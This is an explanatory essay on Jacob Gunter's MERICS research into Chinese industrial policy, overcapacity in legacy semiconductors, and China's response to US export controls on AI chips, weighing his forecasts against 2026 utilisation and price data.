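# Jacob Gunter on Chinese industrial policy in semiconductors and AI

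## Gunter's account of how Chinese industrial policy creates overcapacity

Jacob Gunter analyzes China's political economy and heads the Economy and Industry program at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a research institute in Berlin. He studies how the Chinese government builds up industries it considers strategic, notably semiconductors, and how this affects manufacturers elsewhere. According to his MERICS staff page, *Jacob Gunter*, he previously spent four years at the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China as its "Lead Pen", the lead writer of its position papers.

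Gunter co-wrote most of his relevant work. *The party knows best* (October 2023), by Max J. Zenglein and Gunter, described how President Xi Jinping had reorganised the economy around strategic goals. *Beyond overcapacity* (April 2025), which Gunter wrote with Brown, François Chimits, Antonia Hmaidi, Abigaël Vasselier and Zenglein, explains most fully why China builds more factories than it can use. A shorter explainer by Esther Goreichy, Gunter and Stec, *China's overcapacity and the EU*, followed in May 2025. In February 2026, Goreichy and Gunter answered their critics in a MERICS comment, *China's overcapacity threatens to reshuffle global industrial bases*. The two also launched MERICS's *China Overcapacities Monitor*, a set of online charts that the institute last updated in October 2026.

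### Legacy chips and advanced chips

Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process with a size in nanometres, and smaller means newer. The chip chapter of MERICS's 2025 report (titled *Beyond overcapacity* in the web edition) defines legacy chips as those at 28 nanometres and above. These go into household appliances, cars and machinery. Advanced chips, at roughly 16/14 nanometres and below, go into smartphones and AI systems. These are the chips that US export controls (rules that ban or license sales of technology abroad) have restricted since 2022. China can therefore be short of advanced chips, which it struggles to make, while it overproduces legacy ones.

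The boundary matters less to many buyers than the labels suggest. Zenglein and Gunter point out that a 22-nanometre chip can do much of what a 14-nanometre chip does in a phone. They use this example to explain that Beijing will often settle at first for technology a step or two behind the best because it is close enough to replace most imports.

### From household savings to exports

Gunter and colleagues define overcapacity as more production capacity than a company, country or market can use profitably, so that some of it stands idle. Companies everywhere, not just in China, build too much in good years. The extra supply pushes prices down, the weakest producers close, and the remaining capacity roughly matches demand. Gunter and colleagues argue that in China the state hinders these closures.

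Their explanation begins with China's savings rate, which they put at 34 percent, against 24 percent in middle- and high-income countries. They do not define the rate, but it presumably refers to households, since Zenglein and Gunter had earlier put gross saving, which also counts companies and government, at close to 45 percent of GDP. Families save partly to cover illness and old age, because the state provides little social insurance. Public spending on health, education, social security and employment came to 8.1 percent of GDP in 2022.

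This gives the banks cheap deposits, which they have to lend out. Xi wants the money to go to the "real economy", which mostly means manufacturing, and his government's crackdowns on property developers and internet companies have made the alternatives less attractive. Around 30 percent of medium- and long-term loans went to industrial firms in 2024, twice the share in the previous decade. Household investors have responded to the same signals.

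Subsidies come on top of the credit. In their MERICS comment, Goreichy and Gunter cite an International Monetary Fund estimate of around 4.5 percent of GDP. Electric cars show how the layers add up. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, counted more than USD 230 billion of support between 2009 and 2023. Foreign firms could build electric cars in China only through joint ventures until 2018, which gave local makers time to grow. Hundreds of companies entered the market. The central government had wound down most of its direct subsidies by 2022, but provinces and cities kept up their own, along with cheap loans, cheap land and a preference for local brands in public purchasing. (In chips, the best-known instrument is the Big Fund, a central state investment fund.)

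When companies start losing money, local officials step in. A provincial governor's career depends in part on jobs and growth, so a failing carmaker is the governor's problem too, and more credit usually postpones it. Gunter's argument depends on this support, because without it failing companies would close and the losses would end. In *For China, "involution" is a blessing as well as a curse*, Gunter's MERICS colleague Yanmei Xie explains why so many provinces build the same thing. The party judges local leaders against their peers, so they all chase whichever sector the central government currently favours. In the first half of 2025 Anhui, an agricultural province, imported as much semiconductor equipment as Jiangsu, a coastal manufacturing power. Some local governments even bar steel products from neighbouring provinces.

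Chinese households do not buy enough to absorb the output. According to Zenglein and Gunter, household consumption made up 38.5 percent of China's GDP in 2021, compared with typically about 50 percent in middle-income countries and about 60 percent in rich ones. Consumer confidence collapsed during the Covid pandemic and has stayed low since.

With too few buyers, producers cut prices. The Chinese term for price wars so fierce that they destroy profits across an industry is *neijuan*, or involution. In 2025, 24 percent of industrial firms made losses. *How Do the West's Concerns About China's Overcapacity Stack Up?* (Wang, Yu and Jia, 2024) cites an industry specialist who said that Chinese makers of electric and hybrid cars, apart from the market leaders, generally lost 10,000 to 30,000 yuan (about USD 1,400 to 4,200) on every vehicle. Xie's essay adds that the firms that survive these price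 wars become very good at cutting costs, which is one reason Beijing has little incentive to change the system.

Chinese firms export what they cannot sell at home, and China's trade surplus reached a record USD 1.2 trillion in 2025. As US tariffs cut exports to the United States, which were 28 percent lower in the fourth quarter than a year earlier, exporters turned to Southeast Asia and, to a lesser extent, to Latin America and the EU. Foreign sales also help to keep the system going because they let Beijing avoid the painful steps of closing plants or shifting income to households. The surplus is only a rough measure of overcapacity, however, because part of it comes from domestic substitution, the replacement of foreign suppliers with Chinese ones, which lowers imports whether or not any factory stands idle.

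### The indicators

Gunter and colleagues used four case studies (steel, passenger cars, legacy chips, and the electrolyzers that make hydrogen from water) to list the most common warning signs.

| Policy drivers and indicators | Market drivers and indicators |
|---|---|
| Provincial and local support, such as subsidies and cheap loans | High demand from downstream buyers |
| Direct support from the central government | Fierce domestic competition |
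| Support for innovation and R&D | Widespread low profits or losses |
| Intervention that prevents consolidation | Falling prices |
| A large presence of state-owned enterprises | |

On this basis they expected overcapacity to emerge first in legacy chips, simpler industrial machinery, IT equipment, simpler medical devices and pharmaceuticals. Electrolyzers, new materials and more advanced machinery and medical devices would follow.

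The list is better for flagging possible overcapacity than for confirming it, because it mixes causes with symptoms and a healthy young industry could show several of the signs at once. Lu Feng, a Peking University economist whom Wang and colleagues interviewed, similarly says that electric car prices can fall because competition has intensified or because larger plants are cheaper to run. Idle capacity is also an ambiguous sign. Chinese electrolyzer factories ran at about 14 percent of capacity in 2023, but factories in the United States and Europe ran at roughly the same rate, and Gunter and his co-authors thought it too early to call the Chinese investment excessive.

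### "A feature, not a bug"

The strongest claim in the 2025 report is that overcapacity is "a feature, not a bug" of Xi's economic policy. The policy puts self-reliance above profit and efficiency, and accepts surplus factories as a result. Self-reliance here means making critical technologies at home so that no foreign government can cut off supply. The report concludes that Europe should not count on Beijing to fix overcapacity, even though doing so would benefit China.

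The idea goes back to *The party knows best*, where Zenglein and Gunter applied it to consumption. In Xi's economic thought, they wrote, the low household share of GDP is a feature of the system rather than a structural problem, because consumers might not buy what the party wants them to. The report also put technological self-reliance at the centre of Xi's agenda, even at the expense of efficiency, and cited productivity figures as evidence of the lost efficiency. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 22 percent between 2003 and 2011 but by only 5 percent between 2011 and 2019, while Chinese technology advanced quickly. Zenglein and Gunter's explanation is that a company which spends heavily to develop something it used to import closes a technology gap without becoming much more productive. By spring 2024 Gunter was applying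 the same phrase to overcapacity, in a passage that Wang and colleagues quote.

Calling overcapacity a "feature" of Chinese industrial policy fits the record rather well if the word means a predictable side effect that the leadership will accept rather than give up its priorities. Gunter and colleagues describe the city of Shaoxing, where officials moved the textile-dyeing firms into one industrial zone and merged them. Consolidation of this kind leaves fewer companies but more output. The city then expected its share of the national market to rise from 30 to 40 percent, and the party's main newspaper presented it as a success. The evidence is against the other reading of "feature", that the leadership wants surplus factories. Premier Li Qiang listed overcapacity among the economy's problems in March 2024, and a study for the European Parliament (2026) found that people in China regard it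 as an unwelcome result of industrial policy and an obstacle to self-sufficiency.

### Beijing's answer and the critics' objections

Chinese officials reject the claim of overcapacity. They have told foreign governments that exports simply show competitive advantage, and in July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce published a position document on the "so-called excess capacity issue". The ministry argues that supply and demand are never in lasting balance in a market economy, and that shifts in global capacity reflect international specialisation. China Daily's *'Excess capacity' claims rejected* (2026) reported that Vice-Minister Yan Dong accused governments worried about their own competitiveness of using the term to justify protectionism.

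Figures on idle capacity alone give Beijing's position some support. The Brussels think tank Bruegel puts capacity utilisation at around 76 percent in China in late 2024 and roughly 78 percent in the EU, a small difference. Gunter's case rests instead on what happens when plants are unprofitable and their owners would normally have to shut them. He and his co-authors also grant that Chinese companies have a competitive advantage, but they trace much of it to state support and a protected home market.

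Western critics have other objections. In The Star's *Overcapacity* (2025), the economic historian Adam Tooze asks why foreigners should not simply accept the cheap cars that Chinese taxpayers have paid for. The Cambridge development economist Jostein Hauge sees ideology behind the accusation of overcapacity. Goreichy and Gunter consider three such arguments in their MERICS comment and find some merit in each.

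Gunter and his co-authors agree that consumers gain from cheap goods in the short run. But in sectors such as electric cars, they write, Chinese firms' margins depend entirely on state support, which also lets the firms outlast rivals who answer to shareholders. The harm therefore comes after those rivals have gone, and it will not occur everywhere, since the 2025 report classes most of China's exports to the EU as "benign". They cite steel as a warning. Europe long treated cheap Chinese steel as a gain for its manufacturers, and saw the loss of its own mills as a security risk only after Russia invaded Ukraine.

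In reply to the objection that Chinese green technology could speed up the energy transition, Goreichy and Gunter argue that the world can need solar panels and still have too many factories making them, since Chinese solar manufacturers lost money in 2024–25 despite record exports. They add that when a few firms dominate a market, those firms have less reason to invest in research. In *China Says It Has Too Much Competition*, a more recent commentary from October 2026, Sorensen reports that China is on track to make enough panels to meet its projected domestic demand five to eight times over. But Sorensen also reports that many solar companies are going bankrupt, so at least some firms do leave this industry.

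The third objection is that China is only repeating what Germany and Japan did. Goreichy and Gunter do not object to export-led growth. They argue that market economies close unprofitable capacity and put the capital to other uses, while in China state-directed lending and a belief that factories are a form of national power prevent this. This is their most important reply because it summarizes the general mechanism. However, they give no closure rates for Germany or Japan, so the size of the difference remains unclear.

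### The anti-involution campaign

By 2025 Xi himself was criticizing local officials for overinvestment, and Beijing had begun a campaign against involution. The campaign uses price floors and capacity cuts in solar, forced mergers in electric cars, and stricter rules on replacing old capacity in steel and chemicals. At the end of 2025, MERICS's *Overcapacities Dashboard*, an earlier version of the monitor, concluded that the campaign had not brought about the necessary consolidation.

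The government went further in September 2026, when the state planning agency and the market regulator issued rules for deciding when a manufacturer sells below cost. The law already forbade this but did not explain how to calculate cost. Regulators start from the company's own production cost. If they cannot establish it, they use the industry average and allow some margin below it, according to Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026). Yu's *China Sets Cost Rules to Curb Industrial Price Wars* (2026) reports that regulators may also adjust the calculation for a manufacturer that runs far below its industry's usual utilisation. The planning agency says that the campaign is showing results but that irrational competition remains prominent in some industries.

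So far the results are hard to find in the data. Factory-gate prices rose 0.4 percent in August 2026 after falling in July, but MERICS says producer price inflation returned in 2026 because of AI-related chip shortages and higher commodity prices caused by the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. A record 23.8 percent of firms are losing money. Unsold stock surged in the first half of 2026 even though exports boomed. The trade surplus did narrow in those months, because China paid more for energy and bought more electronic components for AI hardware, with little contribution from Chinese consumers.

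The biggest change has been in investment. In April 2025, Gunter and his co-authors described double-digit annual growth in manufacturing investment, but that investment has now fallen below its 2025 level. MERICS attributes the fall to the weak economy and the debts of local governments, which can no longer afford to support firms as they did, and not to the campaign. If that is right, tighter finances have begun to restrain investment somewhat, which Gunter thought policy would not do. But investment is still growing in the sectors that Beijing ranks highest, and the remaining manufacturing investment is concentrating in a few strategic fields, including high-tech and IT.

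## Legacy chips: state money, new factories and the dispute over a glut

Chips are one of the strategic fields where China is still adding factories, and the field where Gunter's predictions are easiest to check. In April 2025, Gunter and colleagues forecast overcapacity in legacy chips, though it is a little unclear how strongly they meant it. They titled the chapter "an emerging area of overproduction", a milder description than they gave steel or cars, but wrote that supply "will far exceed domestic demand at current projections". A year and a half later, China's two largest contract chipmakers are running at or near full capacity and charging more.

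### The Big Fund

The Big Fund supports the industry by buying shares in chip companies. In their study for the European Parliament, *Industrial overcapacities, with a focus on China*, Mayr, Musitz and colleagues (2026) describe such equity investment as the most important form of state support for Chinese chipmaking. It suits new factories because, unlike a loan, it has no repayment date.

The published totals for the fund look inconsistent, but they mostly count different things. Gunter and colleagues write that it deployed roughly USD 40 billion in two phases between 2014 and 2023, with a third in progress. Mayr and colleagues give CNY 138.7 billion for the first phase (2014), CNY 204 billion for the second (2019) and CNY 334 billion for the third (2024). The first two add up to nearly USD 50 billion, so the lower figure probably leaves out money that the fund had raised but not yet invested.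 MERICS's *Semiconductors*, an online dashboard, puts the total since 2014 at more than CNY 686 billion, or about USD 95 billion. That implies about CNY 343 billion for the third phase, CNY 9 billion more than Mayr and colleagues give, and one of the two may simply contain a typing error. (The dashboard's timeline also lists CNY 2 trillion and CNY 3.4 trillion for the second and third phases. Both are ten times too high, as the euro amounts beside them make clear.)

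*Thin Ice*, a May 2024 report by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, gives a much larger figure of more than USD 150 billion over a decade. The figure covers state subsidies for chipmaking in general, not just the Big Fund. Chipmakers also receive tax breaks, research grants and cheap loans.

The fund's first phase put 67 percent of its money into front-end factories, which build circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. This matters for the argument about a glut because the money went mainly into production capacity. The second phase invested more heavily in design and equipment.

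### Local governments, investors and buyers

Provinces and cities run their own chip funds on the same model. Shenzhen launched a ten-year fund of CNY 5 billion (about USD 700 million) for chip startups in October 2025. Gunter and colleagues blame the combined central and local money for a huge increase in the number of companies.

Private investors followed, partly because of the Little Giants programme, through which the government selects promising small and medium-sized firms for support. Its main fields include new-generation IT and new materials, both relevant to chips. Selected firms find it easier to raise money because investors expect the state to back them. Gunter and colleagues report that private investors were still putting money into chips even though many design firms were going bankrupt. They quote a Chinese investment commentary predicting that domestic substitution would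 sustain the industry in the long run.

Chinese buyers have been switching to domestic suppliers. After the United States restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, other Chinese firms feared the same treatment and accepted higher costs for a supply that Washington could not cut off. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household electronics, launched a chip fund of USD 1.45 billion even though it was not under sanctions. The government also pushes firms to buy domestic chips. A European chipmaker told Mayr and colleagues that informal rules require newly approved electric cars to contain 30 to 50 percent domestic chips within three to five years. Officials and industry associations pass on such demands in closed meetings, so outsiders can hardly check them.

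The change shows in the sales of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Around 2019, foreign customers took 60 percent of its production. In the third quarter of 2026, China accounted for 90.8 percent of its sales, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Gunter and colleagues count this switch as a driver of overcapacity because it draws in investment. But it also fills the new factories with orders, which works against a glut inside China.

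As in other industries, local governments also hinder closures. They want a "complete supply chain" in their own territory, so they prop up struggling chip companies and resist mergers. Hua Hong, a contract manufacturer of legacy chips, avoided bankruptcy thanks to subsidies between 2018 and 2020. The industry has consolidated somewhat, especially in chip design. An industry executive quoted in CSIS's *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity*, a 2024 paper by Andreas Schumacher, sorts China's legacy factories into three groups: unproductive or even mothballed plants, small plants that are less efficient than Western ones, and globally competitive plants. Without local protection, most of the mothballed plants would probably have been sold or scrapped.

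### Why a subsidised factory keeps producing

To illustrate the effect of the subsidies, suppose a factory can process 50,000 wafers a month. Its fixed costs, mainly for the building and the machines, are USD 30 million a month whether or not it produces anything. Materials, power and other costs come to USD 400 a wafer, and customers pay USD 900 a wafer.

| Monthly figures | No subsidy, 90% use | State pays half the fixed costs, 90% use | State pays half the fixed costs, 60% use |
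|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers sold | 45,000 | 45,000 | 30,000 |
| Sales | USD 40.5m | USD 40.5m | USD 27m |
| Other costs | USD 18m | USD 18m | USD 12m |
| Fixed costs left to the factory | USD 30m | USD 15m | USD 15m |
| Result | USD 7.5m loss | USD 7.5m profit | Break-even |

Without a subsidy, the factory loses USD 7.5 million a month at 90 percent of capacity, or about USD 167 per wafer. It would still be foolish to stop at once, because each wafer brings in USD 500 more than the added cost of making it, and an idle factory would lose the full USD 30 million. So the owner keeps producing until the machines need replacing or the lenders lose patience. The factory should then close, because at this price it would have to sell 60,000 wafers a month to break even and it can make only 50,000.

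If the state pays half the fixed costs, the factory breaks even with 40 percent of its capacity idle, so the owner has no reason to close it. At 90 percent utilisation, the owner could cut the price to about USD 733 a wafer without losing money. An unsubsidised competitor with the same costs and utilisation would lose about USD 333 a wafer at that price.

The example exaggerates the contrast with other countries, since they also help pay for chip factories. European programmes cover an average of 30 percent of the investment in a new plant. Mayr and colleagues think Chinese support, though opaque, is probably higher. It also covers running costs and began many years earlier.

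### Capacity, utilisation and prices

Gunter and colleagues cite a forecast by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, that China would hold 39 percent of the world's capacity for mature-node (legacy) chips by 2027. In October 2023, TrendForce had forecast 33 percent. Rhodium put China's share at 31 percent at the end of 2023, up from 17 percent in 2015, while Mayr and colleagues give 30 percent for 2024. These estimates may not be fully comparable, but if they are roughly right, China's share would have to rise fast to reach 39 percent by 2027.

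It could do so because China is adding legacy capacity while others cut back. Legacy chipmakers use wafers 8 or 12 inches across, and most new factories use the larger size, which yields more chips per wafer. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026) attributes nearly 70 percent of the expansion in 12-inch legacy capacity to Chinese firms. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung are closing or converting 8-inch lines, and TrendForce expects world 8-inch capacity to keep shrinking into the first half of 2027.

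A 39 percent share would not in itself amount to a glut, because roughly 35 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity is in China and its factories need many chips. Mayr and colleagues make a similar comparison with cars. China built 33.8 percent of the world's motor vehicles in 2024, and a large share of them were electric cars, which contain three to ten times as many chips as petrol cars. By that standard, China's 30 percent share of legacy chip production was rather low.

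The latest figures for factory use are high. SMIC used around 80 percent of its capacity at the low point of 2024 and 93.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *芯片涨价函满天飞，晶圆厂先成大赢家？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In the third quarter, it used 97.3 percent of its capacity of 1.12 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, according to *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026), a report by the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经). The same report gives Hua Hong's third-quarter figure as 102.9 percent of its rated capacity of 636,000 wafers.

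TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) reports that prices rose in turn, by an average of 5 to 15 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, and of 5 to 10 percent in the following quarter for the scarcer 12-inch processes. Hua Hong raised its prices by about 10 to 15 percent over the year. With a 15 percent price increase and SMIC's 97 percent utilisation, the invented factory above would make a small profit without any subsidy.

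Much of the demand comes from AI servers, which need many power-management chips from legacy factories in addition to processors. As Taiwanese manufacturers switch to these more profitable chips, customers for display and camera chips move to Chinese suppliers. Some demand also comes from Chinese customers replacing foreign chips with domestic ones. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, concludes that Chinese contract manufacturers can fill their factories and earn money on legacy chips, largely because Chinese customers buy from them.

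The utilisation figures have two limitations. SMIC's figure covers the whole company, including its advanced chips, so Hua Hong's is the better guide to the legacy market. Both companies are also among the industry's strongest, so their results are not evidence about the small or mothballed plants in Schumacher's paper, where Gunter's account suggests any surplus capacity would be.

### Is there a glut?

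Most analysts who looked at the question in 2024 did not find a glut. Rühlig (2024) denies it most firmly, in *Curbing China's legacy chip clout*, a brief for the EU Institute for Security Studies. Rühlig points out that Chinese factories were already running at close to 80 percent of capacity, which the industry regards as ideal, and that demand was growing quickly both in China and abroad. Europe alone would need to import at least 8.2 million wafers' worth of chips a year by 2030, even after building all the factories it had announced. Rühlig concludes that Chinese supply meets real demand, and that the danger for Europe is dependence on a supplier that could cut it off for political reasons.

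According to an unpublished industry study cited in Paul Triolo's *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China* (CSIS, 2024), Chinese legacy capacity could cover about 37 percent of domestic demand in 2020 and would cover about 90 percent by 2030 if companies built every factory they had announced. China would still fall short of its own needs, which is hard to reconcile with Gunter's prediction that supply will "far exceed" domestic demand. Gunter and colleagues also write of a "growing gap between supply and demand", but the source they cite for it is an article about Chinese carmakers' plans to buy more domestic chips. Mayr and colleagues nevertheless list them among the researchers who see no present gap, which fits the word "emerging" in the chapter title better than it fits the text.

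However, the demand figures are weak too. Schumacher explains that chip shipments to China are a poor measure of Chinese demand, because manufacturers put many of the chips into products for export. One European chipmaker's chief executive estimated that about half of the company's deliveries to China went back to Western buyers in this way. Counting what Chinese device makers need may also mislead, since they may have too much capacity themselves. A proper estimate would have to start from what consumers buy, across about 80 types of product. The supply figures are not much better. Several forecasts rely on a survey in which an industry association calls chip companies to ask about their plans, and Mayr and colleagues' interviewees particularly doubted the Chinese answers.

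Rhodium takes a position between Gunter and the sceptics. In 2024 its analysts found the utilisation data "inconclusive", because rates at SMIC, Hua Hong and the newer firm Nexchip were moving towards the world average. They were more worried about how Chinese firms pay for their expansion. From 2015 to 2022, Chinese contract manufacturers spent far more on new plant relative to their sales than foreign competitors did, which Rhodium links to state backing and political urgency. Some of this spending is normal for a young industry that has to build factories before it can sell chips. Triolo, by contrast, found that the margins, investment and depreciation of SMIC and Hua Hong compared well with industry averages.

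Triolo also argues that contract manufacturers rarely overproduce, because they only make what customers have ordered. This is true of unsold chips, but idle capacity can still do harm by pushing prices down. According to Chinese trade press reports that Rhodium cites, SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip offered lower prices in late 2023 to win customers from foreign competitors, who responded by cutting theirs by 10 to 30 percent. As in the table's example, a factory with low fixed costs can fill its lines by charging less. Its own utilisation then looks healthy, while the surplus shows up in its competitors' results. The 2024 data therefore neither showed nor ruled out the problem Gunter describes.

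Averages hide large differences between types of chip. Mayr and colleagues consider a general glut unlikely but see disproportionate Chinese expansion in a few products:

- **Sensors.** China's share of world output rose from 10 percent in 2020 to 19 percent in 2025.
- **Silicon-carbide power chips.** These handle high voltages, for example in electric cars. China had 42 percent of world capacity in 2023, and forecasts put it at 50 percent by 2026.
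- **Microcontrollers.** These are small computers on a single chip that run things like car seats and washing machines. An interviewee at a European chipmaker said Chinese firms were adding capacity on a massive scale.

The same interviewee expected overcapacity in legacy chips "across the board", because demand forecasts had fallen. But Rhodium considers microcontrollers relatively safe from a flood of cheap imports, since customers who switch suppliers have to rework their software and products around the new chip. Both views could be right if the surplus stays in China.

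Schumacher suggests that governments should spend less time on this question. A reliable answer may take many years, while governments can investigate dependence on China and unfair pricing now. One executive estimated that some Chinese legacy chips sold for up to 30 percent less than Western ones. Schumacher's advice is sensible for policymakers, but it does not help to judge Gunter's prediction, which is about surplus capacity.

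### The shortages of 2026

The AI boom has also made memory chips, which hold a computer's data, scarce. Contract prices for one common type, DDR5, rose by almost 30 percent in one quarter of 2026. Memory is largely a separate market from legacy chips, so this shortage is consistent with the forecast of a glut. Triolo notes that the industry does not usually count memory as mature-node production, because manufacturers make most of it with newer processes. A legacy factory cannot simply switch to DDR5 when the price rises.

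Expensive memory may reduce demand for legacy chips, because phones and laptops contain both and people buy fewer of these devices when prices rise. TrendForce expected expensive memory to hold back sales of consumer electronics in the second half of 2026 and reported that many customers were trying to postpone the price increases that contract manufacturers had planned. SMIC reported weak demand from makers of phones and consumer electronics in the third quarter.

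The shortage of legacy capacity is much stronger evidence against Gunter's forecast, at least on timing. The overcapacity that Gunter and colleagues expected "in the short term" had not arrived by the end of 2026, and SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects a severe shortage of capacity in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028. Zhao has an interest in predicting a shortage because he sells that capacity, but TrendForce also expects mature-node prices to keep rising in 2027, and Chen (2026), in *Vanguard International Semiconductor sees AI demand lift mature-node prices through 2027*, reports a similar outlook from a Taiwanese competitor.

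China's chip exports more than doubled to USD 341 billion in the first ten months of 2026, but this does not support the forecast of a glut. The figure covers every kind of chip, including memory, and is inflated by higher prices, whereas a glut would normally push export prices down.

Whether the forecast is wrong or just early depends on what happens when demand weakens. Most factories are profitable during the boom, so it can't show whether officials would keep unprofitable ones open. In 2020, Hua Hong looked like a company that subsidies had kept alive for no commercial reason. Its factories are now full, but the same support could look wasteful again in 2029.

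A surplus is most likely in 12-inch production. The shortage began with 8-inch wafers, where global capacity is shrinking, and in May 2026 TrendForce still saw no severe shortage of 12-inch legacy capacity. SMIC is adding 12-inch lines in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin. Huxiu warns that the 12-inch capacity Chinese firms have been adding since 2024 could set off another price war if demand does not keep up.

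## AI chips: how China has responded to US export controls

Gunter writes little about AI chips in his main publications. The clearest argument in them about US export controls concerns older, or "legacy", chips. In April 2025, Gunter and colleagues wrote that the controls had "further strengthened China's ascendancy" in legacy chips, because they affect only advanced chips. This is probably because chipmakers that cannot buy the machines for advanced chips can still buy those for legacy chips, so they expand legacy production while advanced chips stay scarce.

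Gunter's other remarks are more general. In Table.Media's interview *How does China benefit from the tariff dispute with the US* (2025), he said that China had reduced its dependence on Western technology and increased domestic production. Half a year later, in *Shockwaves Made in China*, Gunter and Huotari (2025) described Huawei as the "spider in the web" that organises networks of companies from semiconductors to AI, but still counted semiconductors among China's weaknesses.

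In *The Trade-Offs of Innovating in China in Times of Global Technology Rivalry*, a report on foreign companies in China, Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter (2025) argue that Beijing courts foreign suppliers of strategic technology as long as they are far ahead. Once a Chinese rival is "good enough", Beijing pushes the foreign suppliers out so that the rival gets their sales and can spend more on research and improve its products faster. This worked in high-speed rail, telecoms equipment and electric cars. With AI chips, Washington has made part of the decision for Beijing by removing the foreign supplier early.

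### The controls since 2022

The controls cover the chips that train and run AI models, and the equipment and software China would need to make its own. In August 2022 the Biden administration told Nvidia, the US company that leads the world in AI chip design, that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could acquire the H100, and while China's own chipmaking was still limited. Broader restrictions followed in October. Uznańska writes in *A siege broken?* that the 2022 measures were meant to keep China from making chips smaller than 14 nanometres but proved porous. In mid-2025 SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make 7-nanometre chips.

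The US tightened its export controls in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell in China. In January 2025 the US extended its licensing rules to 16/14-nanometre chips but exempted smaller chips for cars, according to Caixin Global's *How Chinese Chipmakers Could React to Tighter US Export Controls* (2025).

The Trump administration then stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*. Later it also allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The H200's processing power is nine times the maximum under the US control thresholds, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

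### Fewer chips, more customers

The controls reduce the computing power that Chinese AI companies can use now. They also give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and this benefit grows over time.

Developers have written most AI models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so switching to another chip is expensive. Huawei's alternative, CANN, was still unreliable in mid-2025, and developers hesitated to move their models to it. If they can no longer buy Nvidia chips, more of them have to switch. Huawei then learns what to fix, which makes switching easier for later customers.

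MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips* reports that the Chinese government has begun directing companies to buy domestic AI chips. These chips use more electricity, so the government subsidises energy for data centres that install them. The MERICS analyst Wendy Chang calls the policy "a giant bet" that domestic technology can compete and that Chinese AI will not suffer in the meantime.

But Chinese chip designers can benefit from more customers only if they have enough chips to sell. *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025) gives the fullest MERICS account of this supply problem. Hmaidi also worked on the overcapacity report, but Gunter is not an author of this one. Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips in 2024, while Nvidia sold more than 1 million H20s in China at higher prices. All Chinese designers compete for SMIC's limited 7-nanometre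 capacity, and Huawei has access to as much as 70 percent of it. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, is also scarce. China could not yet make it, and Huawei had reportedly stockpiled it from South Korea before the controls took effect.

These shortages affect the design of the chips too. Huawei's Ascend 910C consists of two older 910B processors in one package. Chang and colleagues report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek considered it inadequate for training models. According to CFR, DeepSeek's researchers put its performance at 60 percent of an H100's. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. This uses more electricity, which China has in abundance, but it also requires more chips from the same crowded factories.

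Developers can generally switch to new chips more easily for running a finished model than for training one. Chang and colleagues report that a full version of DeepSeek's model can run on chips from Huawei and three other Chinese designers, and MERICS reports that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have announced new versions tailored to domestic chips. Chinese chips can therefore replace Nvidia's for some everyday use, but this does not show that DeepSeek could train its best models on them.

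### What Beijing did when it could buy the H200

The H200 decision gave Beijing a chance to buy better chips again, but Beijing took only part of what was on offer. In January 2026 it let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order some 400,000 H200s, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. Those chips would have the processing power of about 2.4 million H20s, roughly twice what Nvidia sold in China in 2024. Even if an H200 were no better than an H100, Huawei would need about 670,000 910Cs to match them. Beijing's approval did not guarantee delivery, and US security reviews reportedly delayed some exports.

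Chang describes the approval as "a reality check" for China's chip ambitions, because the leading AI companies still need Nvidia to keep pace. Beijing also limited the imports and steered smaller companies towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon. This fits Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter's account well if Chinese chips are good enough for some buyers but not yet for others.

It also weakens the argument, made by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others, that tighter controls only speed up China's self-reliance, while selling it more chips would keep it dependent. Looser controls now would probably do little to slow China's drive for self-reliance, because Beijing did not abandon it when Washington relented. Earlier controls probably did speed it up. CEPA's *Chip Export Controls Don't Work* argues that the controls accelerated Chinese innovation and hurt US exporters,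 and Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the October 2022 controls "turbocharged" the drive for self-reliance.

### The gap in computing power

The United States still has a large lead in AI computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, projects that unless US policy becomes much stricter, the total AI computing power installed in the United States in 2027 will be roughly six to seven times the total available to Chinese firms.

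Many of the AI chips that Chinese firms use are still American. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* puts one Chinese company's planned output of 750,000 new AI chips in a year at less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its US competitors produce. If China had only domestically made chips, its gap with the United States would be far wider than sevenfold. The additional capacity comes from legal purchases, smuggling and renting chips in other countries. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At one to two kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be very roughly a million chips.

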